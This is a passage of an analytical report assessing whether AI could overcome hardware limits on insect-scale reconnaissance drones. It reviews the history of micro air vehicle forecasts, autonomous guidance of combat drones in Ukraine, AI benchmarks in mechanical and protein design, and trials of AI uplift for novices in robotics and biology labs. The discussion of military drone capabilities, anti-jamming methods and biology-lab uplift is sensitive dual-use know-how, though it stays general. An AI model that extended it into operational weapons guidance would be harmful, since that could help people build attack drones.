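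They allotted 36 g of the aeroplane's 49 g to the propulsion system, including its battery or fuel, 6 g to the airframe, 2 g to flight control, 3 g to the radio and 2 g to the camera. Level flight would take 4.2 W of electrical power, and turning, climbing and gusts could double that. They assumed a battery with 0.8 MJ/kg, half of RAND's figure, and said it would take a year or two to develop because existing small batteries couldn't release their energy fast enough. They also warned that batteries were unlikely to be powerful enough for a hovering MAV "for some time".

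In October 1997, MIT Technology Review reported that DARPA had started a $35 million programme based largely on the laboratory's concepts. In a press release that December, DARPA (1997) set the size limit for an MAV at six inches, or about 15 cm. It wanted real-time pictures, a range of up to 10 km, a speed of up to 30 miles per hour and missions of 20 minutes to two hours. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Microspies*, the six-inch limit was arbitrary but turned out to make practical sense.

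The best-known result was the Black Widow, from the Californian company AeroVironment. It had a six-inch wingspan and flew for more than 20 minutes at 35 miles per hour while sending back video. Morris gives its weight as 80 g, about 60% more than Davis and colleagues had planned. A rival from Lockheed-Sanders, the MicroStar, could navigate by GPS, but its 12-inch wingspan was twice the limit.

The Black Widow could carry the extra weight because of a clever design. Smithsonian magazine explains that an ordinary aeroplane shape, shrunk to a six-inch span, could hold up only about 21 g at 30 miles per hour, while the necessary equipment brought the weight to 57 to 85 g. AeroVironment's engineers made the wing almost circular to fill the whole space the rules allowed. They used a stripped-down camera of the kind found in home video recorders and tiny Swiss motors they could buy. A six-inch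 reconnaissance aeroplane was therefore largely intelligence-limited in the mid-1990s, because the parts were on sale or nearly so, but someone had to work out how to arrange them.

Fuel was a much harder problem than wing shape. Because petrol stores far more energy per gram than a battery, Davis and colleagues expected suitable miniature engines in one or two years. Engineers at MIT were working on a jet engine the size of a shirt button, with a compressor designed to spin 2.5 million times a minute. A team at the Georgia Institute of Technology was developing a "chemical muscle" that flapped a robot's wings with gas from a chemical reaction. The principle of each device was well understood and the benefit was obvious, but the small drones that armies later bought run on batteries.

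DARPA's programme ended without a product for soldiers. Newton, writing for FlightGlobal, reported that the agency spent around $35 million, largely on fixed-wing demonstrators, before shelving it. However, the forecast by Davis and colleagues was fairly good. They got the size, speed and date roughly right, though the actual aircraft was heavier than they predicted and its endurance was near the bottom of their range. They probably succeeded where RAND failed because they started from parts that existed or nearly existed, added up their masses and allowed for realistic losses.

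### The housefly in *Pesky Critters*

The most ambitious forecast came later, in a paper written at the US Air Force's Air War College. *Pesky Critters* (Kloeppel, 2005) argued that an uncrewed aircraft the size of a housefly was "feasible and worth exploring". Its opening scenario takes place in 2015, but its conclusion gives a target of 2020 or 2030. Kloeppel thought the earlier target would require a military sponsor within five years.

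A housefly weighs about 0.04 g and has a wingspan of 14 mm. Berkeley's magnetic flyer weighs half as much, but it can't leave its magnetic field. Lu and colleagues' robot has a battery and weighs about 25 times as much as a housefly. Kloeppel's target was therefore not met by 2020, and meeting it by 2030 would require a very large improvement in four years.

Kloeppel acknowledged many of the obstacles: batteries couldn't provide long flights, antennas and cameras might not shrink, and wind and rain would make the robot most useful indoors. He proposed a dragonfly-sized craft as an intermediate step. He also quoted engineers' specific expectations, so readers can see which parts improved as hoped.

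Sensors have become much lighter. In 2004, a team at the company Centeye was flying an optical sensor that weighed 4.5 g and used about 170 mW, and believed that a 10 mg version was feasible. The comparable sensor on MIT and Cornell's robot weighs 90 mg, which is a fiftieth of the 2004 sensor's mass but nine times the mass the team thought feasible. Motion sensors and microcontrollers have shrunk to 14 mg and 7 mg, respectively.

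The forecasts about power were too optimistic. Ron Fearing's team at Berkeley was building a 0.1 g robotic insect, which he expected to need 20 to 30 mW of electrical power and to fly for ten minutes on a lithium battery. Fifteen years later, Harvard's robot of about the same mass needed a peak of 150 mW and couldn't carry a battery. Kloeppel considered fuel cells the most promising power source. The research programme he cited was aiming for a 4 cm² cell that would deliver 10 mW, a fortieth of what Lu and colleagues' robot draws.

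The electronic parts, which much larger industries also wanted for phones and cars, improved most. The actuators and high-voltage circuits for insect-sized drones have no such market. An AI system that designs these drones today can use twenty years of progress in sensors and computing, but much less progress in the parts that move the wings.

### The CIA's dragonfly

In the 1970s, the CIA built the Insectothopter, a flying machine with about the mass that RAND later chose. Its engineers wanted it to carry a miniature listening device. They first considered a mechanical bumblebee but rejected it because of the bee's erratic flight, and an amateur entomologist on the project suggested a dragonfly instead. According to the CIA, the Insectothopter was 6 cm long and 9 cm wide, weighed 1 g at launch and could fly 200 m in 60 seconds.

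A watchmaker built it. It carried a small amount of gas-producing propellant instead of a battery. The gas drove a tiny oscillator that flapped the wings, and the excess escaped at the back to give extra thrust. An operator was meant to steer it by shining a laser on a strip of two metals that bends when heated. The same laser would carry the sound back.

The CIA says that it dropped the craft because crosswinds of more than 5 miles per hour pushed it off course. However, in a declassified project report released in 2019, the engineers say that controlled flight under power had "not yet been achieved". They report that they had repeatedly steered an unpowered, gliding version with the laser on an indoor range, but had made only limited powered flights outdoors, with the controls fixed. Another copy of the CIA's papers lists steering up and down, as well as left and right, among the work still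 to do.

The report also says that the powered craft kept its heading to within about 6 degrees in winds of up to 10 miles per hour. This seems to contradict the museum's account, but both may be true, because a craft can keep pointing in the right direction while the wind carries it sideways. Speed wasn't the whole problem, since the Insectothopter flew at about 3.3 metres per second and a 5 mile-per-hour wind blows at 2.2. In principle, a perfect pilot could have turned it 42 degrees into a steady crosswind at that speed and still covered almost 150 m in a minute.

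The 1 g Insectothopter had no way to sense and correct its own drift. In the 1970s this was a hardware limit, because no sensor or computer was nearly light enough for it to carry. Today the sensors weigh milligrams, and much of the remaining work is design. The Insectothopter's energy supply still compares surprisingly well with modern ones. Fifty years later, Lu and colleagues' robot, which had the same mass, made a height-controlled flight that lasted about as long, though it hovered, which takes more power than flying forwards on wide wings.

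### Hummingbird and hornet

After the six-inch programme, DARPA paid AeroVironment to develop a hovering robot that looked like a bird. The company demonstrated the robot, called the Nano Hummingbird, in 2011. AeroVironment reported that it had a wingspan of 16 cm, weighed 19 g and carried a video camera. An operator flew it by remote control in and out of a building through an ordinary doorway.

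AeroVironment says that the robot met all of DARPA's milestones for the flight tests. It had to hover for eight minutes without external power, reach 11 miles per hour in forward flight, and drift no more than 1 metre in a side gust of 2 metres per second. The gust requirement indicates how modest the expectations were, since 2 metres per second is only a light breeze.

The Nano Hummingbird appeared on the cover of *Time* but never became a standard military drone. Ten years later, its project manager, Matt Keennon, told AeroVironment (2021) that small flapping craft naturally shake, which makes good video hard to record. He said he would improve the wings first if he built another. Among very small animals, he called the dragonfly "the ultimate micro UAV", but he said a hummingbird would again be a great choice.

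Flapping robots with cameras had already become much lighter than this. In 2008, Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands presented the 3 g DelFly Micro, which could fly for about three minutes, according to Scientific American's *Robot dragonfly takes flight*. It was the third in a series whose first model, three years earlier, weighed 23 g. A camera drone only fifteen times as heavy as a bumblebee has therefore been possible for 18 years. If armies wanted small size most, one might expect drones developed from it to be in service.

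Armies instead chose a small helicopter, the Black Hornet, which the Norwegian company Prox Dynamics developed. British soldiers were using it in Afghanistan by 2013. The first version weighed about 16 g and fitted within DARPA's six-inch limit. It had roughly the minimum endurance DARPA had wanted, but its range was much shorter than 10 km, and it arrived about 15 years after the American programme began. An American company that is now part of Teledyne later bought Prox Dynamics and released larger versions.

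| Craft | Date | Mass | Endurance | Range or speed | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insectothopter | 1970s | 1 g | 1 minute | 200 m | Never operational |
| Black Widow | About 2000 | 80 g | Over 20 minutes | 16 m/s | Demonstrator |
| DelFly Micro | 2008 | 3 g | About 3 minutes | 5 m/s | Demonstrator |
| Nano Hummingbird | 2011 | 19 g | 8 minutes in hover | 5 m/s | Demonstrator |
| Black Hornet, first version | About 2012 | 16 g | 20–25 minutes | About 1 km | In service |
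| Black Hornet 3 | 2018 | 33 g | 25 minutes | 2 km | In service |
| Black Hornet 4 | 2023 | 70 g | Over 30 minutes | Over 2 km | In service |

The Black Hornet's mass rose more than fourfold between its first and fourth versions, while its endurance rose by perhaps a third. The extra mass went into other improvements, including better day and night cameras and the ability to fly in rain and in winds of about 25 knots (13 metres per second). The first version flew at only about 5 metres per second, so it could not have made headway in such winds.

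This growth is informative because the makers already had a smaller craft and knew how to build one. Batteries, cameras and processors improved during the same decade, and the designers could have used those gains to make the drone lighter at the same performance. Instead, they used the gains, and added weight, to improve the pictures and let the drone fly in bad weather. For this customer at least, the smallest useful drone seems to be much larger than the smallest possible one. The forecasts of swarms of insect-sized drones depend on this trend reversing.

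### The mosquito-sized robot of 2025

The robot that China's National University of Defence Technology showed on state television in June 2025 might seem to be such a reversal. A student held it between his fingers and said it was suited to reconnaissance and special missions. It had two leaf-shaped wings, a thin black body and legs as fine as hairs.

That is good evidence that the university can make a very small airframe. Harvard and other laboratories had been making similar ones for more than a decade. The robot would be militarily important if it could fly by itself and gather information, but the public has only the description as evidence for those claims. Press reports gave its size and mass but no flight time, range, payload or top speed. They also left out whether it carried a battery or a camera, how an operator would control it, and how it coped with wind.

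The missing figures matter because the mass budget is so tight. The drive circuit in Lu and colleagues' robot weighs 173 mg, well over half of the 0.3 g reported for the television robot. If the television robot used similar piezoelectric actuators and the same circuit, it would have about 127 mg left for its wings, actuators, body, battery and sensors. Yu and colleagues' sensor package would take 78 mg of that. A different actuator or a much lighter circuit could change the calculation, but either would be an important advance.

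Sixteen months after the broadcast, Lu and colleagues at the same university published their robot, which is more than three times as heavy and still can't navigate by itself. It would have been strange to publish this robot if the university already had a 0.3 g one that could fly and navigate by itself. Another team may have kept a better robot secret, but on the open evidence, the broadcast showed an airframe of the kind that laboratories already had, not a working reconnaissance drone.

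### What software added in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of what better software can do for drones whose hardware stays almost the same. Both sides use large numbers of small quadcopters, which pilots steer by watching video from the drone. The quadcopters typically weigh a kilogram or more, about a thousand times as much as Lu and colleagues' robot. Their radio links often fail near the end of a flight, because of jamming or because the drone drops below the horizon. Developers therefore added software, usually along with a small computer board, so the drone can finish its flight without a pilot.

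Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful missions from 10–20% to around 70–80%. This 3.5- to 8-fold improvement came with almost no change to the airframe, motors or battery, so success at this task had been largely intelligence-limited.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's piloted drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. If the right baseline is the 20 to 40% that did reach them, the same guidance improves results by a factor of only about two to four. Neither estimate comes from a controlled trial. Units with the new software may have had better pilots or easier conditions,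 and developers have a reason to report their best results.

Better software left the other limits largely unchanged. A drone with better guidance still has the same battery, so it can stay up for only minutes or tens of minutes and cover perhaps 10 or 20 km. Software can extend that range a little by choosing a more efficient route, but it can't add energy to the battery. Cold weather reduces the battery's capacity. Fog and darkness blind an ordinary camera, whether a person or software interprets its pictures, and strong wind or icing can keep small quadcopters on the ground.

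Both armies also countered jamming with hardware. They fitted some drones with a spool of optical fibre that unwinds in flight and carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam. The spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag. Since one design overcame jamming with software and another with a new component, it would have been wrong to assume in a threat model that only AI could overcome it.

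The Ukrainian result doesn't transfer easily to insect-scale robots. A quadcopter that weighs a kilogram can lift a computer board of a few tens of grams and power it with a tiny fraction of its battery. The software made a large difference because the drone could already fly far enough, carry a good camera and cope with moderate wind. A robot that can hover for two minutes indoors has none of these abilities for software to use.

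### Secrecy and demand

Governments may have better machines than they admit. The CIA released the Insectothopter papers quoted here more than 40 years after the project, so an equally secret project from the 1990s could still be unknown. The International Spy Museum's *Insectothopter* page states that intelligence agencies now use similar devices that are fully controllable and even smaller, but it gives no source or performance figures. The one secret programme whose records are open had trouble with wind and control, as public researchers did, and its papers describe no breakthrough in energy storage. Although this is only one case, it gives some reason to doubt that secret laboratories are decades ahead in every component at once.

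A lack of demand could also explain the absence of tiny drones. Kloeppel complained that Air Force leaders thought of uncrewed aircraft as ordinary aircraft without a pilot, and that nobody was sponsoring very small ones. DARPA allotted about $12 million over three years to the technologies that its most advanced micro air vehicles would need. Kloeppel estimated that a fleet of 100,000 robotic flies would cost about $2 billion, even at $20,000 each. Nobody has openly spent close to that amount. The forecasts failed under three decades of modest research budgets, and that failure can't show what two superpowers would achieve if they mobilised their industries, as *AI 2027* imagines.

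Low demand is also hard to separate from hardware limits, because an army is unlikely to ask for a drone that can't fly in a breeze. The Black Hornet is the clearest case of a small drone that armies did want and buy. Its makers made it larger, even though they had money and ten years of improvements in electronics.

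## Experiments with AI as engineer and as helper

So far, insect-scale robots have improved because skilled engineers designed better hinges, actuators, circuits and controllers. An AI system might take over some of that work or teach it to someone less skilled. How much difference this would make depends on whether the system's designs work when built, and whether it can find better materials, control a machine and guide a beginner through hands-on work. Researchers have tested AI on each of these, in settings ranging from drawings on a screen to eight weeks in a laboratory.

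### Mechanical design

Many tests of AI's mechanical skills use computer-aided design (CAD) software, which makes precise three-dimensional models of parts. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) gave AI agents 100 tasks in a CAD program called FreeCAD. An agent here is a language model that can operate software and act on the results. In 40 tasks, the agent had to rebuild a part from an engineering drawing. In the other 60, it worked from a written description, and 30 of these also required it to edit the part. A separate program compared each result with the specified shape and dimensions and awarded partial credit.

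The best of 13 systems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 running in the company's coding tool, averaged 61% in September 2026. Flawed parts can earn partial credit, so this is not the share of parts it got right. It averaged 85% on the drawings and, if every task counts equally, about 45% on the written descriptions. The agent did much better when it had a drawing to copy, which a new kind of flying robot doesn't have.

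*CADWorld* (Dong and Liu, 2026) tested agents in the same program on 200 longer tasks, including assembling parts, analysing stresses and preparing instructions for machine tools. The agents had to use the program's windows and menus, as a person does. The best of seven agents completed 17.5% of the tasks, compared with 87% for an expert. Weaker agents often failed to produce a valid file, while stronger ones more often produced files with the wrong geometry or structure. Some of the gap may reflect difficulty with the menus rather than poor engineering, so an agent that writes scripts for the program might do better.

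A part can also match its specification and still be useless. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) tested whether agents could design whole mechanisms from 46 families, such as clamps, alarm clocks and coin sorters. The requests left many details open, and a physics simulation checked whether each mechanism did its job. The models best at three-dimensional modelling were not necessarily the best at designing mechanisms that worked.

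The agents in *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026) had to design parts that could carry a given load within a given space. After each attempt, a program calculated the stresses in the part, and the agent could use the results to revise its design up to ten times. The part's safety factor, which is its strength divided by the stress it has to bear, had to fall within a target range. The upper limit matters a great deal in an insect-scale robot because unnecessary strength adds mass that could have gone to the battery.

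This cycle of drafting, simulating and revising could plausibly help with a part like the wing hinge that Kim and colleagues redesigned, because a computer can run many stress simulations in a day. But the team learned only from a long flight with a real robot that the artificial muscles would wear out next.

All four benchmarks evaluate designs in software, so at most they show a gain in design. They don't test whether a laboratory could cut and assemble the parts, or how the finished machine would behave. They also leave out choices like how to arrange the actuators, which mattered most in Lu and colleagues' battery-powered robot. An agent's skill at CAD may not indicate whether it could suggest a good arrangement.

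### Proteins, where design was the bottleneck

AI has had clearer physical results in protein design, because making proteins is already routine. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines the protein's shape and what it can attach to. The hard part has been choosing the order, after which laboratories can make the protein with standard methods.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose language models can now do some of this work through reasoning and code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each target. Specialised models had supplied the amino acid sequences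 and picked the candidates for testing, so the success rate doesn't reflect GPT-6.2's work alone. RFdiffusion, an older model built specifically for protein design, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

The success rate was much higher for redesigning part of a working protein. In a second set of experiments, 128 of 182 redesigned sequences for small antibodies attached to their targets, as did 179 of 272 fragments based on therapeutic antibodies. Anthropic has reported a similar project that designed proteins from scratch. Its model Claude generated 318,000 designs in 64 hours, according to *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), by the technology outlet 机器之心. A laboratory tested 211 of them, and 17 (8%) met the researchers' standard for binding.

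An 11% success rate is very useful when tests are cheap. If each design had an independent 10.9% chance of working, a laboratory that tested 26 designs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked. A protein laboratory can test hundreds, but building 26 different prototypes of a robot by hand would be a very large project.

The gain here was in design, and laboratory tests with real molecules confirmed it. The experiments measured only whether the proteins attach to their targets, which is an early step towards a useful medicine. Even so, the result is roughly what one should expect of an intelligence-limited capability, where a better designer produces working objects almost immediately because the means of making them already exist.

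### Batteries and actuators

A promising formula gets a battery researcher less far than a promising sequence gets a protein designer, because the researcher still has to work out how to make the material and get it to work with the rest of the battery cell. AI can help a great deal with the search for formulas. In January 2024, researchers from Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described using AI models and simulations to search more than 32 million candidates for solid electrolytes, the materials that carry charge between a battery's electrodes. They narrowed the list to 18, then made and tested samples from the most promising family. The new material's main attraction was that it replaced some of the lithium with sodium, not that it would let a battery store more energy per gram.

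Even an excellent new electrode material improves a whole cell only modestly, because the electrode is only part of the cell's mass. Suppose, as an invented example, that the positive electrode makes up 30% of a tiny cell's mass, the negative electrode 20%, and the case, foils and electrolyte the other 50%. If an AI system finds a positive electrode material that stores twice as much charge per gram at the same voltage, the cell needs only half as much of it. The cell's mass falls by 15%, so its specific energy rises by about 18%. In Lu and colleagues' robot, a battery of the same mass with that improvement would extend the longest flight from about 240 seconds to about 280. Doubling the flight time through the battery alone would require improving several parts of the cell at once, including the packaging.

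A new actuator material would also have to meet several requirements. Karpelson and colleagues' piezoelectric ceramic was already fairly close to its limit, so a much bigger gain probably requires a different material or a different way of using this one. The material must also last, and testing that takes time even if a computer proposes the material quickly. At 330 wingbeats per second, a test to 300 million cycles, the life of an insect's wing hinge, takes ten and a half days of continuous flapping.

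Ten days isn't long, though. A car battery has to survive years of charging, but a small robot could use a battery that works only once. Its makers could test that battery on a four-minute flight in four minutes. Slow testing is therefore a weaker objection to AI-designed parts for small robots than for cars. The slower steps are likely to be making the new material, turning it into a very small part and finding out why the first versions fail.

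AI could also speed up these steps if it were good at deciding which experiment to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this with 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics. Each agent received the laboratory's records up to the decision and had to commit to the next step. The agents were graded on criteria based on what the laboratory had actually decided. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

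When given one-sentence hints, the agents often showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to use it, so a better model or prompt might close much of the gap. The laboratory's choice may not have been the only good one, and battery research could be easier or harder for AI than biology. But the result fits a broader pattern that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, published in Scientific American. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot, but that it helps less in the laboratory.

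### Controlling robots

Simulation is a convenient way to isolate how well an AI model controls a robot, because every model gets the same body. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reported how well language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model was tested on ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, it had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new scene with a different room and layout.

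OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Success varied widely by task. Every model succeeded at walking to a goal, and GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, so it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. All the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

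All the models used the same robot body, so the best model's lead came from better control. The failures are harder to interpret. The models may have controlled the hands badly, or three-fingered hands may be poorly suited to wet plates and loose cloth. If a skilled person could load the dishwasher by operating the same simulated robot, the task would be intelligence-limited. A simulation also can't show how real joints wear or whether a simulated grip would hold a real plate.

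Robot control has improved very quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, combines results from several robot benchmarks into an index. The index rates each control program by its odds of beating an older program, π0. The odds for the best program rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous twelve months. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best program completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in those three months. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are still slow.

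Progress is this fast partly because developers can run a new model on an old robot as soon as the model comes out. Batteries can't improve in that way. Nigel projects that the specific energy of next-generation car cells will rise by less than half by 2035, even at the top of the range. Specific energy and robot control scores measure very different things, but an assessor who expects flight times to rise as fast as the scores will probably be wrong.

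The most relevant test for small drones is *Project Pilot* (mid-2026), by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Andon Labs asked 15 models to write software that would let an ordinary quadcopter navigate an office and follow a person. It split the job into five simulated tasks and compared the models' results with those of software its own staff had written with the help of coding agents.

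The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat that software on four of the five tasks in at least one of ten runs, but its average run did so on only three. The models did worst at turning video of the office into a three-dimensional map, where the best score was about 47% of the staff's. When Andon Labs tried Claude Fable 5's software on a real drone, the drone couldn't get from one room to another. Errors in the map led it to fly towards a wall that the software had identified as a doorway.

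That failure was in software, because the same drone completed the whole job with the staff's program. The task was intelligence-limited for the AI, and newer models have done steadily better at it. The tests took place at low speed in one indoor layout, so they can't show how well the software would work outdoors. They also started with a drone that anyone can buy. An AI system could similarly write a small control program for an insect-scale robot, but the program, like earlier learned controllers, would not extend the robot's flight time.

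### Helping people with physical work

The experiments most relevant to misuse threat models are controlled trials of uplift in hands-on work. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a small trial with a robot dog. In August 2025, eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, split at random into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, whose best model at the time was Opus 4.1, and the other had only the internet. Each team had one day to make the robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program the team wrote, and finally with no human control.

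The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Most of its advantage came from working out how to connect a computer to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude followed incorrect claims online and gave up on the easiest method too early. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, and the gap might have been larger without it.

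Claude didn't speed up every task. Once the team without Claude had a video connection, it was quicker to write a control program and to track the robot's position. But the control program from the team with Claude was much easier to use, because it showed live video instead of occasional still pictures. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball on its own.

A newer round shows that such a result can quickly go out of date. In June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (*Project Fetch*, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 most of the same programming tasks, with no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands. The table compares the total time on the four tasks that both original teams had completed, and the amount of code each wrote in the experiment.

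| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks | Lines of code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four people without Claude, August 2025 | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Four people with Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, June 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

The model's time is an average of three trials with similar times. The model still couldn't fetch the ball, because it moved the robot into position behind the ball but pushed with too little control. People using a hand controller had managed this after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was physically capable of it. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do the same with more time and supporting software.

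In both rounds, Claude mainly saved people time learning how an unfamiliar machine communicates. The robot dog was a finished commercial product that could already walk, and nobody had to design or repair it. The first round involved only two teams, whose members all used Claude every day at work and may have felt lost without it. The second round had no new group of participants, so it measured what the model could do alone, not how much it would help a beginner.

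Much of laboratory work depends on careful handling and on noticing when something has gone wrong, so it tests a different sort of help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading language models of the time as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks for eight weeks, with safety training but no teaching.

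The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to rule out a real effect in either direction. In the 95% confidence interval, the success rate with AI ranges from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

The other measures were somewhat more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The share of people who reached a given step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across the four main tasks. In an analysis added after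 the trial, they estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial found a modest gain in learning time and early progress, but no clear gain in finished work. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

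Tests done at a computer had suggested a much bigger effect. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties by early 2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. An assessor relying only on results like these would have expected far more people to finish the laboratory work.

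*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the models and reports that the models often gave wrong advice. This advice therefore accounts for some of the difficulty that could naturally be attributed to the novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. The paper also reports that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the AI's limitations may already have eased.

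The reanalysis covered the quality of the advice but not how well beginners carry it out, so it can't show how many more of them would succeed with a 2026 model. The 2025 trial is also a poor guide to this. If better advice raises completion rates a lot, an assessor should treat more of this kind of work as intelligence-limited. If the rates hardly change, beginners are probably limited mainly by practice and dexterity.

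Building an insect-scale robot has more in common with the laboratory trial than with the robot dog, since it takes weeks of delicate handwork and a mistake may show up only when the robot fails to fly. But Hong and colleagues gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so their trial measured what AI adds once the hardware is in place. For someone without a suitable workshop, a large gain in such a trial would overstate what AI could help them build.

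## Arguments over whether greater intelligence would remove the limits

Trials of 2025 and 2026 models can't show what a far more capable AI could do. Someone who expects superintelligence can accept every measurement of today's batteries and robots and still argue that a good enough researcher would invent the missing parts. If so, a "hardware-limited" threat is only delayed for a short time. Others argue that a superintelligence would find a better method, that a different machine could do the same job, or that experts have wrongly declared things impossible before.

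### Inventing the missing part

The most developed case for very fast invention is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper estimates that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the research effort available from AI grows at least 25-fold. AI effort grows this fast because the computation needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year and the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Once the total research effort of AI systems matches that of humans, the combined effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

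To estimate what this would do to technology, they use a common type of economic model, in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to

R^λ / A^β

R is research effort and A is the level of technology already reached. The exponent β reflects how discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. The exponent λ is below 1 if people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort over that decade. Even their conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, gives a ten-million-fold increase.

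The required increase depends heavily on λ. In a simple version of this model where research effort has long grown by 4% a year, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires about a 900-fold increase if λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, so that doubling the number of researchers adds only 41% to their output, it requires about a 27,000-fold increase. Both figures are far below ten million, so diminishing returns alone probably don't refute the argument.

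A more serious problem is that R counts only thinking. Suppose a new actuator takes ten years to develop, with four years spent thinking and six spent making samples, testing them and building tools. If an AI does all the thinking instantly, the actuator still takes six years. To finish in one year, its makers would also have to do the physical work six times as fast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow progress, so they raise their estimate of the required research effort another tenfold. They also argue that AI could put millions of years of thought into choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. Simulations could replace some experiments, and robots could eventually run others. This argument is good for small robots, because their tests can be short and cheap. Some of the six years in the example would probably be spent on prototypes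 that a better researcher would not have built.

Another of their replies is less convincing for robots. They argue that overall progress depends on the average across all fields, so mathematics and computer science could supply a century of progress even if medicine stood still. That may be true of technology as a whole, but a robot needs particular parts, and a breakthrough in mathematics doesn't make up for a weak battery. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the contrasting possibility that the slowest component determines the rate of progress. The paper is about AI research, but the point applies even more clearly to a machine that can't fly until every part works.

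Chemistry also limits how much energy a battery can store. The first commercial lithium-ion cells, in 1991, stored about 80 Wh/kg, and the best conventional cell in production now stores 351, an improvement of about 4% a year. Another hundred years at that rate would give about 24,000 Wh/kg, more than four times the theoretical ceiling for lithium-air batteries, so a "century of progress" in batteries can't mean a century of growth at the same rate. The ceiling still leaves room for a roughly 15-fold improvement, which would be more than enough for a bee-sized robot to hover for an hour. Chemistry therefore doesn't rule out the better battery that the argument depends on, but someone would have to develop it and make it very small.

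### What intelligence has to wait for

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between predicting instant transformation and predicting little change. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots helps little once it runs out of planes. Extra intelligence likewise helps little once something else is scarce. Amodei lists five things that could be scarce or fixed, and each has a counterpart in small robots.

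| Amodei's factor | Why more intelligence may not help | Example for an insect-scale robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments take time, and many must follow one another | Testing a wing hinge to an insect's standard takes ten and a half days of flapping |
| Need for data | Theories can't replace missing measurements | Nobody knows how an untried actuator material will wear |
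| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors make chaotic systems unpredictable | The exact gusts around a building a minute from now |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and other people's choices get in the way | A supplier who refuses to sell a part |
| Physical laws | They don't change | The minimum power needed to hover |

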